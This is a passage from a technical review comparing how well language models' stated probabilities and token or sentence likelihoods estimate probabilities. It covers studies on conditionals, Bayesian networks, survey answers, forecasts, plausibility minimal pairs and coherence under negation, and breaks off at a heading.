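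Kim and Kang did not test models that reason before they answer. The results on mathematics suggest that, for such models, the token score of the final answer would be close to 1 almost regardless of whether the answer is right. When a model returns no token probabilities, its stated numbers can be compared only with sampled answers. Tian and colleagues made that comparison in 2023, on models that are now several generations old.

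## Comparisons on whole statements: conditionals and Bayesian networks

The tests on questions with known answers mostly measured how likely a model's own answer was to be right. A statement like "Nicole will get sunburned" is about an event that could turn out either way, and the best estimate of its probability may be 0.85 rather than close to 0 or 1. Two studies compare stated probabilities with token scores on such statements. One scores whole sentences but has no correct probabilities to check the scores against, while the other has reference probabilities but scores only single words or short labels.

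### 144 conditionals

Orth and colleagues took their statements from an earlier experiment on people by Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues. The experiment used 12 everyday scenarios with 12 conditionals each, all of the form "If A, then B". In a third of the conditionals, A supports B, as sunbathing supports getting sunburned. In another third, A counts against B ("If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then her skin will continue to be pale"). In the rest, A is irrelevant to B ("If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned").

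The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. In five runs at a temperature of 1, each model rated the probability of B assuming A and, separately, that of the whole conditional. The researchers also computed sentence probabilities for B and for the whole conditional, which they placed after the word "Statement:", and used perplexity as a further measure to account for length.

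The table shows how each token score correlated with the stated probability. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their order.

| Scored text and model | Sentence probability, Pearson | Sentence probability, Spearman | Perplexity, Pearson | Perplexity, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: Llama 8B | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.28 | −0.32 |
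| B: Llama 70B | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| B: Qwen 7B | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| B: Qwen 72B | 0.16 | 0.33 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| If A, then B: Llama 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| If A, then B: Llama 70B | 0.11 | 0.31 | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| If A, then B: Qwen 7B | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| If A, then B: Qwen 72B | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Perplexity correlates negatively because unexpected text has a high perplexity. A Pearson correlation of 0.19, the highest for sentence probability, means a straight line would explain less than 4% of the variation in the stated numbers. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, correlated at least as strongly as sentence probability in every comparison, so length probably accounts for part of the mismatch, but not most of it. Random variation between the five runs cannot explain much either, because at the levels of agreement Orth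 and colleagues measured, it would reduce a correlation by little more than a tenth.

These figures show that the two methods measure different things, but not which one is right. Nobody knows how often people in Nicole's position get sunburned. The correlations would look much the same if only the stated numbers were accurate, if only the sentence probabilities were, or if neither were. People rated the same statements in the earlier experiment, but Orth and colleagues compared those ratings only with the models' stated ratings. Human ratings are not frequencies anyway, and some statements had only three raters.

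The correlations also compare statements about different subjects in different words, which is where sentence probability works worst. The dataset would allow a fairer test. For example, "She will get sunburned" appears both after the assumption that Nicole sunbathes and after the assumption that she knows what a computer is, so the scored text has the same length and wording in both cases. Orth and colleagues do not report correlations within such pairs, so sentence probability may follow changes in the assumption better than their table suggests.

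Stated numbers for whole conditionals have a different problem, because they depend on relevance as well as probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen 72B rated conditionals in which A supports B 0.30 higher than those in which A is irrelevant to B, after controlling for the stated probability of B given A. This figure pools ratings of how probable the conditional is with ratings of how acceptable it sounds. People also rate irrelevant conditionals lower. Asking the model to assume A and then rate B is therefore a better way to get the probability of B given A than asking how probable "If A, then B" is.

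### Advantages and disadvantages of the two methods

Orth and colleagues also set out the general case for and against each method, which this table condenses.

| Method | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct elicitation | Can use the meaning of the whole statement and the model's background knowledge; lets the model reason first; needs no access to token probabilities; often better calibrated than token likelihoods in chat models | Gives a single number with no breakdown by token; varies between samples |
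| Sentence probability | Well defined and repeatable; breaks down by token; supports likelihood ratios; matches what the model learned in pre-training | Penalises longer statements; depends on the choice of normalisation; changes with paraphrase and tokenisation |

Most of these entries follow from how the methods work. The calibration entry needs evidence, which the 144 conditionals can't provide because they have no known probabilities. Orth and colleagues base the calibration claim on a study by Tian and colleagues that did not score any sentences.

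### Probabilities from Bayesian networks

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, had numbers to check against. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend directly on which. In a very small network, an arrow runs from "smoking" to "lung cancer", which makes smoking the parent of lung cancer. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its possible states for every combination of its parents' states. With invented numbers, the table for lung cancer might be:

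| Smoking | Lung cancer | No lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| No | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each row adds up to 1. Multiplying entries from different tables gives the probability of any combination of states. If 20% of people smoke, the probability that someone smokes and gets lung cancer is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Each entry also gives a reference probability for a statement such as "a smoker will get lung cancer".

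Nafar and colleagues used eighty networks from bnRep, a collection drawn from academic papers in fields such as medicine, engineering and law. The models received the arrows and a description of each node, and had to fill in the probability tables. Only some of the published tables come from data, while others come from experts or are artificial. Because the collection is public, the models may have seen some of the tables in training, as Nafar and colleagues acknowledge.

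They used two prompting schemes. SepState uses a separate prompt for each state and rescales the answers to sum to 1. If a model gives a smoker a 0.15 probability of getting lung cancer and a 0.90 probability of not getting it, the answers add up to 1.05, and dividing by this total gives 0.143 and 0.857. FullDist uses one prompt for the whole row, which the model answers in a form like "(0.15, 0.85)". It needs fewer queries, but the model writes each number after seeing the earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect the rest. Both schemes prompt the model to reason before giving the numbers.

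### Measuring the error with KL divergence

The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the published table with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a reference distribution p and an estimate q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ], over all states x.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With base-2 logarithms its unit is the bit. Suppose the true row for smokers is (0.10, 0.90) and a model estimates (0.20, 0.80). Then

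D = 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.20) + 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.80) = −0.100 + 0.153 = 0.053 bits.

A uniform guess of (0.50, 0.50) has a divergence of 0.531 bits, ten times as much. The score for a whole network is the sum of the divergences of all rows, each weighted by how often its combination of parent states occurs. In the example, the row for smokers would have a weight of 0.20 and the row for non-smokers 0.80.

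### Results on the eighty networks

Token probabilities did worst, even worse than random numbers. Stated probabilities still did slightly better than random numbers when the researchers replaced the node names in the question with unrelated ones. Models that received no descriptions of the nodes also did poorly. The uniform guess was the best of these baselines.

Nafar and colleagues report that stated probabilities outperformed the uniform guess in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and scheme, and in eight of those the difference was significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o with SepState was the strongest overall. SepState did better than FullDist for seven of the eight models.

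A uniform guess is a weak baseline, since it gives every smoker a 50% chance of lung cancer. The result also depends partly on how the rows are weighted. When the researchers weighted them equally, SepState was still the best method, but FullDist did worse than the uniform guess for most models. They caution that beating a uniform guess does not make the estimates reliable enough for medicine or other safety-critical uses.

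The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the comparable models without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is not among the 11 successful combinations under either scheme. The pattern varied by field, though, and o3 with FullDist had the lowest typical error on the social science networks. Telling the models to give only a number, with no written reasoning, did not change the overall results. Reasoning did not seem to help with these estimates, but the study doesn't explain why the reasoning models did worse. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

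### Adding a few data points

A rough estimate can still be useful as a starting point for data. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's estimate as if it came from a small number of imaginary observations, and add the real ones:

new estimate = (α × q + c) / (α + n),

where q is the model's probability for a state, c is the number of real cases in that state, n is the number of real cases in the row, and α sets how many observations the model's estimate is worth. Suppose the model gives lung cancer a probability of 0.20 for smokers, α is 1, and one of ten smokers in the data has lung cancer. The new estimate is (0.20 + 1) / (1 + 10) = 0.109. If the data contain no smokers, the estimate stays at 0.20.

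Combining GPT-4o's estimates with three cases sampled from the true network gave a lower error than either GPT-4o alone or 30 cases without the model. Part of the gain over data alone comes from avoiding zeros. For example, if none of ten sampled smokers had cancer, data alone would put the probability of cancer among smokers at 0. Starting from a uniform distribution also avoids zeros, but starting from GPT-4o's estimates gave a lower error, most clearly with 3 to 30 cases. With 10,000 cases, data alone did best.

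GPT-4o's estimates also helped with classification, which was not scored with KL divergence. The researchers built classifiers for nine real datasets, using only ten training examples to estimate the probabilities. Adding GPT-4o's estimates raised the average F1 score (a measure of classification quality where 1 is perfect) from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for the other.

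### What the token baseline measured

The study never scored a full sentence, so its poor result for token probabilities is not evidence against sentence probability. For the token baseline, Nafar and colleagues described the situation and told the model to reply with only the name of the most probable state, such as "true" or "false". They then took the probabilities of those names from the model's 20 most probable output strings, which is close to a first-token readout.

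The instruction also makes the token probability differ from the probability in the table. Suppose a model has learned that 10% of smokers get lung cancer. The most probable state is then "false", so a model that follows the instruction should answer "false" with a probability close to 1. The answer is correct, but its probability is too high as an estimate of the table's 0.90. The token probability mainly reflects the model's confidence about which state is most probable, not how probable that state is.

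KL divergence then penalizes the resulting near-zero entries heavily. The next table compares it with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and cannot exceed 1. The true probability of lung cancer is again 0.10.

| Estimate for lung cancer | KL divergence (bits) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 (uniform) | 0.531 | 0.40 |
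| 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.860 | 0.10 |
| 0, replaced by 0.00000001 | 2.19 | 0.10 |

An estimate of 0 is as good as an estimate of 0.20 and four times better than the uniform guess by total variation, but about four times worse than the uniform guess by KL divergence. KL divergence has no upper limit as an estimate approaches 0, whereas for the uniform guess it is never more than 1 bit in a row with two states.

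For the token baseline, the researchers gave a state a probability of 0 if it was missing from the 20 strings, which happened in 12% of cases for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before computing the divergence, they added 0.00000001 to every entry, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. A missing state with a true probability of 0.30 in a two-state row would then add about 7 bits to the divergence. A modest number of such entries could therefore be enough to make token probabilities score worse than random numbers. This is an inference from the formula and the method. Nafar and colleagues did not test it by rescoring the token baseline with a bounded measure or by softening its extreme values first.

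The heavy penalty makes sense for this application. If a network gives lung cancer a probability of exactly 0 for smokers, no later evidence, such as an abnormal X-ray, can raise it. An estimate of 0.20 is much less harmful, even though its total variation is the same.

### Known frequencies with a bounded measure

An earlier study of survey answers shows that KL divergence cannot be the only reason token probabilities do badly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked models how groups such as Democrats or Republicans would answer multiple-choice questions about politics, culture and books, and used total variation to compare the models' answers with the true shares from surveys. The models either wrote out the percentage for each option or answered as a member of the group, in which case the researchers read the probabilities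 of the answer letters.

| Model | Stated percentages | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

The raw letter probabilities scored worse than a uniform guess (0.363) for all three models, even without the extra penalty for near-zero entries. Temperature scaling, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate, closed most of the gap for GPT-4 and nearly all of it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The letter probabilities from these two models contained useful information but were too extreme. Scaling helped very little for Llama 3 70B.

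Meister and colleagues used a test that required no knowledge about the world. They told a model the odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens "H" and "T" were far from those odds, but the model could state the odds accurately, and a sequence of 30 simulated flips came fairly close to them. The prompt asked for a random outcome, not the most probable one, so the instruction used by Nafar and colleagues cannot fully explain the failure of token probabilities either.

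Later work on human behaviour suggests that the advantage of stated distributions depends on training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares them with repeated sampling, where a model answers as one individual at a time. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated a distribution, while models built to predict human behaviour tended to do better with sampling. One of the latter, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions but last on stated ones. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also uses stated distributions, but it bases this choice on the results of Meister and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

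### A result in favour of token probabilities

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) found the opposite on 200 short descriptions of financial markets. A model had to classify each one as "Risk-on", "Mixed", "Risk-off" or "Unsure". The probabilities the model assigned to these phrases gave the right classification in 88.5% of cases, while the probabilities it wrote out did so in 81.5%. The phrase probabilities also had a Brier score 0.144 lower. The correct classifications came from a manual check against fixed definitions, not from what the markets did later, so the test measures how well each method picks the right classification. This is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to estimating a frequency.

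A second experiment used 520 artificial scenarios in which the exact probability of each of three states was known. Dixon compared the entropy of the model's token probabilities, a measure of how evenly they were spread, with the entropy of the true probabilities. The correlation was about −0.001, so the raw scores did not indicate how uncertain the situation was. After Dixon fitted a correction on 240 scenarios, the correlation on new ones was 0.742. This is strong evidence that token probabilities can become useful estimates once a researcher has calibrated them on known cases. The experiment did not test stated probabilities, so it can't show which method would have been better.

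### Forecasts

Forecasting questions would be a natural test because each eventually has a known outcome. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared the two kinds of score on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people publish probability forecasts. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each model rated its forecast from 1 to 10, and the researchers separately averaged the token probabilities of its generated answer.

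The study measured how often a model's confidence moved in the same direction as the human forecast after the news. For the best model, this happened in 35.3% of cases with stated ratings and 34.4% with token scores. Stated ratings agreed with the forecast more often for all six models, but always by less than one percentage point, and Yuan and colleagues found no clear winner. They counted any change in a stated rating as a movement but ignored changes below 0.05 in the token score, which makes the small differences between the methods hard to interpret. They compared the models with human forecasts rather than eventual outcomes, so the study cannot show which score was better calibrated against events.

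*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does use known outcomes. It reports that when models predicted which research idea would succeed, the raw probabilities for the answer labels were poorly calibrated. Those labels are again much shorter than a sentence.

None of these newer comparisons computes the probability of a full sentence and checks it against a known frequency or a resolved forecast. The tables from the eighty networks could provide such a test. Researchers could write each entry as a sentence, score it with an open-weight model, fit a correction on some of the networks, and compare the corrected scores with stated probabilities on the others. They would need to correct the stated probabilities in the same way, or the comparison would favour the sentence scores, which had been fitted to the answers.

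## Where token likelihood does well: telling plausible from implausible sentences

Comparing the probabilities a language model assigns to two nearly identical sentences can show which of the events they describe is more plausible, even though each probability is a poor estimate of how probable the event is. The best evidence for reading likelihoods is that, in small models, these comparisons have often been more accurate than the same models' answers to questions.

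### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Both start with the same four words, to which a model gives the same probabilities each time. Dividing one sentence probability by the other therefore leaves only the last word:

"The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" differ only in their last word, so the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of the probabilities of "award" and "battle" after "The actor won the".

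If these two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.002, the first sentence is 40 times as probable as the second. This ratio doesn't depend on how rarely people write about actors or how many tokens the opening has. Word frequency, tokenisation and reporting bias can still affect the last word's probability.

Other pairs use the same words in a different order, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". This reduces the influence of word frequency, but the two sentences no longer start the same way, which can also affect their scores. "The boy" may be a more common way to start a sentence than "The nanny".

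Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the plausible sentence gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

### Measuring compared with asking

Hu and Levy tested whether asking a model about language gives the same results as measuring its probabilities directly. They used three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

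| Experiment | Material | Direct measurement | Question to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | probability of the actual last word | Which word comes next? |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | probabilities of the two endings | Which of these two words is more likely? |
| Sentence judgment | 735 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence | probabilities of the two sentences | Is this a good sentence? (asked about each one) |
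| Sentence comparison | the same 735 pairs | the same | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2? |

Each question came in three forms. In the word experiments, the simplest form asked the question and then gave the unfinished sentence, so the model could answer by continuing it. Another began by telling the model it was a helpful writing assistant. The most complex form gave the unfinished sentence before the question, so the answer was furthest from the text it was about. For all three forms, the researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers, so none of the prompts produced a stated probability.

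Direct measurement was nearly always the most accurate method. In one exception, the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on the archer pairs when asked the most complex question. In a small additional test in Chinese, one of these models chose the better sentence in about 80% of pairs when asked, but in only 60% when its choice was inferred from sentence probabilities.

The design of the sentence judgment experiment favours direct measurement. Direct measurement only requires the model to give the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one, while prompting requires it to answer "Yes" to the good sentence and "No" to the bad one. A model that answers "Yes" every time scores 50%, even if it gives "Yes" a higher probability for every good sentence. Showing both sentences in the same prompt removes this disadvantage, and it raised prompting accuracy for every model that had done better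 than chance.

Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods agreed on individual items. For each pair, they calculated how much higher each method scored the right answer than the wrong one, then correlated these differences across pairs. The correlation was strongest when the task and prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, and it weakened as the task moved from predicting words to judging sentences and as the question moved further from the text it was about.

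### What a model encodes and what it can report

Hu and Levy explain the gap using a distinction from linguistics. Competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. They suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to competence and its answers to prompts to performance. A wrong answer may then mean that the model cannot report a pattern its probabilities encode.

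Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on text that never includes the word "grammatical". Its probabilities could reflect the rules of English perfectly, but it could not answer a question about whether a sentence is grammatical. A question about plausibility likewise requires the model to interpret "plausible", follow the instructions and answer in the right format. These extra demands are hardest for small models.

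The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model's weights and the preceding text fix its next-word distribution, so Katzir thinks its mistakes directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct mistakes when the prompt includes examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. One failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. String probabilities still may not be the best measure of that knowledge, since they also reflect word frequency and writers' habits.

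### Plausible events in base and chat models

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) asked about plausibility explicitly in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested about 2,000 sentences on the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The table shows the accuracy of sentence probability, with the base model first and the chat model second.

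| Example pair | People | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.71 |

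Sentence probability distinguished plausible from implausible sentences for all six models, although people did better. The nanny pairs were hardest, probably because a boy tutoring a nanny is unlikely but possible, while a laptop buying something is impossible. Chat training made little difference on the easier sets but lowered Mistral's accuracy on the nanny pairs by 9 percentage points. Across the three model families, most of the loss in accuracy was on active sentences rather than passive ones like "The boy was tutored by the nanny".

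Prompting was much less dependable. Falcon and MPT performed at chance level with every prompt, while Mistral's results on the nanny pairs depended on the question:

| Method | Mistral base | Mistral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Choosing the more plausible of two sentences | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| A longer prompt that defines plausibility | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating each sentence from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
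| Judging each sentence "Yes" or "No" | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Asking the chat model to choose the more plausible sentence worked clearly better than comparing its sentence probabilities, and about as well as comparing the base model's. Kauf and colleagues argue that likelihoods are consistent across models, but their results do not show that likelihood beats every prompt.

Most of these prompts are first-token readouts, because the researchers compared the probabilities of answers such as "1" and "2". Only the rating used a number that the model wrote, so it is the closest to a stated probability. Its low accuracy is partly due to the scoring. A pair counted as correct only if the plausible sentence had the higher rating, so ties counted as wrong. Two random ratings from 1 to 7 tie one time in seven, so chance accuracy is about 0.43 instead of 0.50. The base model's 0.46 is close to chance, while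 the chat model's 0.61 is well above it. A scale of 0 to 100 might produce fewer ties, but the study didn't test one. Chance accuracy for the "Yes" or "No" judgment is 0.25, because the model had to judge both sentences correctly.

A further experiment shows that scoring a whole sentence can hide a model's sensitivity to context. It used 100 items like "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween" but not after "Anna was definitely a very cute child." The word "beak" was more probable after the helpful context in 90% to 99% of items, depending on the model, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84%. After the surprising "beak", the models adjusted quickly and sometimes gave the remaining words a higher probability in the unhelpful context. When the critical word in a pair is known, scoring that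 word alone may therefore be better than scoring the whole sentence.

### Why a correct ranking is not a probability

Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities to two minimal pairs:

| Sentence | Sentence probability |
|---|---|
| The actor won the award | 0.00000004 |
| The actor won the battle | 0.000000001 |
| The beekeeper smoked the hive | 0.000000000002 |
| The beekeeper smoked the lake | 0.000000000000001 |

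The model ranks both pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 100%. But it assigns the implausible sentence about the actor 500 times the probability of the plausible one about the beekeeper, so no cut-off can separate the plausible sentences from the implausible ones. None of the four probabilities is a sensible estimate of how often the event in the sentence happens.

Rescaling the two probabilities in a pair so that they add up to 1 doesn't solve this. If "award" has a probability of 0.08 and "battle" has 0.002, "The actor won the award" gets 98%. If the other ending were "prize", with a probability of 0.04, the same sentence would get only 67%. But the probability that an actor won an award doesn't depend on which sentence a researcher compares it with. Rescaling also always gives one sentence at least 50% and the other at most 50%, even if both events are nearly certain or both are absurd.

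Real models show the same problem with grammar. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B were right on about 80% of minimal pairs. But when they pooled the sentences from all the pairs, none of the five scores they tested had an AUROC above 0.75, including those that corrected for length or word frequency. They had predicted this from their formula for string probability. No cut-off on plain sentence probability can perfectly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because grammatical sentences have no maximum length, and so infinitely many of them are less probable than any given ungrammatical one.

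### Plausibility or association?

"Actor" and "award" often occur together, so a model could rank that pair correctly by association alone. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs in which the impossible sentence contains the more closely associated words. In one pair, a car was given a parking ticket "by the explorer" or "by the brake". An explorer could conceivably write a ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" is more closely associated with "car".

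On 154 English pairs of this kind, every base model tested performed at or below chance. The models did much better when the possible ending was also typical, or when the impossible one had nothing to do with the context. In a separate test of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on the difficult pairs never rose above chance at any model size or point in training.

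A stricter design scores the same sentence in two contexts. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, used items such as this one:

- Context 1: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left."
- Context 2: "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right."
- Target 1: "The piano is right of Ali."
- Target 2: "The piano is left of Ali."

Target 1 should be more probable after context 1 than after context 2, and target 2 should be more probable after context 2. Each comparison uses the same scored text, as in the likelihood ratios described earlier. Across 4,374 items, all 20 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, did worse than people overall. They did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations like the one above. The accuracy of likelihood scores still varied strongly with item length and word frequency, which had little or no effect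 on people's accuracy.

### Stronger chat models

Newer studies suggest that the advantage of likelihood disappears in many larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, mostly about grammar. Sentence probability was more accurate in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate in models of that size or larger. For prompting, they again used the probabilities of answer tokens.

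Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. Song and colleagues then tested whether the answers drew on the model's own string probabilities. If they did, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a model trained the same way from a different random starting point. They found no such difference. This weakens the idea that an answer is an imperfect report of the string probabilities, and suggests that the two may depend on partly separate knowledge.

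Results on other kinds of sentences are mixed. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all" and finds no consistent advantage for either method. It also fails to reproduce Hu and Levy's finding that agreement falls steadily as prompts move away from direct measurement.

*STRIVE* (2026) uses finer grades of plausibility than a pair allows. Qwen3-30B ranked four candidates for the main role in an event, including one who was unusual but plausible and one who was related to the topic but from the wrong field. Total sentence probability favoured people whom texts mention often, such as doctors, whether or not they suited the event. Two other scores, one that left out the person's own tokens and one that used only those tokens, did not solve the problem. The paper concludes that token probabilities alone cannot identify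 the unusual but plausible candidates or those from the wrong field.

The most recent comparison, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), covers 17 chat models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. It uses 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Comparing sentence probabilities was more accurate than chance in every model and more accurate than prompting in the smaller ones. But asking the model to choose between the two sentences was far more accurate in the larger Gemma 4 models, reaching 95.3% in the largest. Asking for a "Yes" or "No" about each sentence separately was generally less accurate than asking for a choice.

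Pasternak attributes this to chat models rarely adding emphasis unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable as output and the difference between them noisy. In a prompt, the emphasis is part of the input, so it no longer matters whether the model would have written it. To test this, Pasternak replaced capitals and bold type with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which models would hardly ever produce. Accuracy fell for both methods, but by less when the models chose between two sentences. Choosing was significantly better than sentence probability in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5.

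Pasternak compares sentence probability to producing language, and prompting to understanding it. Pasternak regards both as real abilities of a model. A next step would be to test the explanation on plainly false statements, which Pasternak suggests chat models may also avoid writing.

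## Consistency under rewording, negation and other logical relations

Coherence tests only compare a model's probabilities with each other, so they don't require correct answers, as calibration tests do, or someone to decide which sentence is plausible, as minimal pairs do. If a model gives a 70% probability to rain tomorrow and 45% to no rain, at least one number is wrong whether or not it rains.

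| Relation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Options of which exactly one is true | the probabilities add up to 1 |
| A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Two wordings of the same claim | equal probabilities |
| A depends on an unknown B | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

Probabilities that obey all such rules are coherent. The rules are about the probabilities of claims, so researchers can apply them to stated probabilities, first-token readouts and sampled answer frequencies. They can't apply them to sentence probabilities, because those also depend on how a claim is worded.

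### Two bets that guarantee a loss

Suppose a model gives "Nicole will get sunburned" a probability of 0.70 and "Nicole will not get sunburned" 0.45, and someone treats these numbers as fair prices for bets. That person will pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if Nicole gets sunburned, and 45 cents for one that returns $1 if she doesn't.

| Outcome | Owner pays | Owner receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
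| Nicole burns | $1.15 | $1.00 | −$0.15 |
| Nicole doesn't burn | $1.15 | $1.00 | −$0.15 |

If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, a trader could buy both tickets from the owner and make a guaranteed profit. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this theorem into a measure of incoherence. An imaginary trader chooses a stake bᵢ on each event i, negative for a bet against it, with all stakes adding up to at most 1 in size. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

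largest over all stakes b of [ smallest over all outcomes j of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. For Nicole, the trader bets half a unit against each statement and makes 0.075. The same number measures the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. Lowering both by 0.075, to 0.625 and 0.375, makes them add up to 1, and no smaller maximum change would.

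Incoherent probabilities also matter outside betting. If a model gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.40, a program that rejects everything below 0.50 will reject both, so what the program does depends on how someone phrases the question.

### Negation in Qwen3.8-27B

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for this problem. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a medical paper support a "yes", a "no" or no clear answer to the paper's research question.

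For each of the three labels X, they asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. A tenth question asked which label applies. Each item had three negation pairs, for a total of 480. They asked the model each question separately, with its reasoning mode off.

Li and colleagues obtained a stated probability and a first-token readout, in which the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were rescaled to add up to 1. The table also includes Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text.

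| Score | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first-token readout | 0.293 | 0.736 | 66.5% | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.054 | 11.9% | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 19.0% | 1 | 31 |

In the last two columns, a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes" and one below 0.5 as "no". With the first-token readout, both a statement and its negation came out as "no" in 196 of the 480 pairs. The average probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment".

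The readout fell even further below what coherence requires when the question named the other two labels instead of using "not", so that word was not the main cause. Double negatives don't explain the result either, because removing the labels whose negation is a double negative, such as "not contradiction", raised the average violation to 0.385. The readout was no more coherent when it was confident. It often gave a label a probability near 0 without giving a high probability to the statement that the label did not apply.

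The stated probabilities violated the rule less often, but by a large amount when they did. They were also coarse, with 70% of the 960 answers being either 0.95 or 0.05. The two readouts came from the same model and erred in opposite directions, so part of the incoherence must come from how the probabilities were read.

Li and colleagues used a first-token readout and never scored the whole sentence "The label is entailment", so the figure of 0.293 is not evidence about how sentence probabilities behave.

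### Jev's remaining faults

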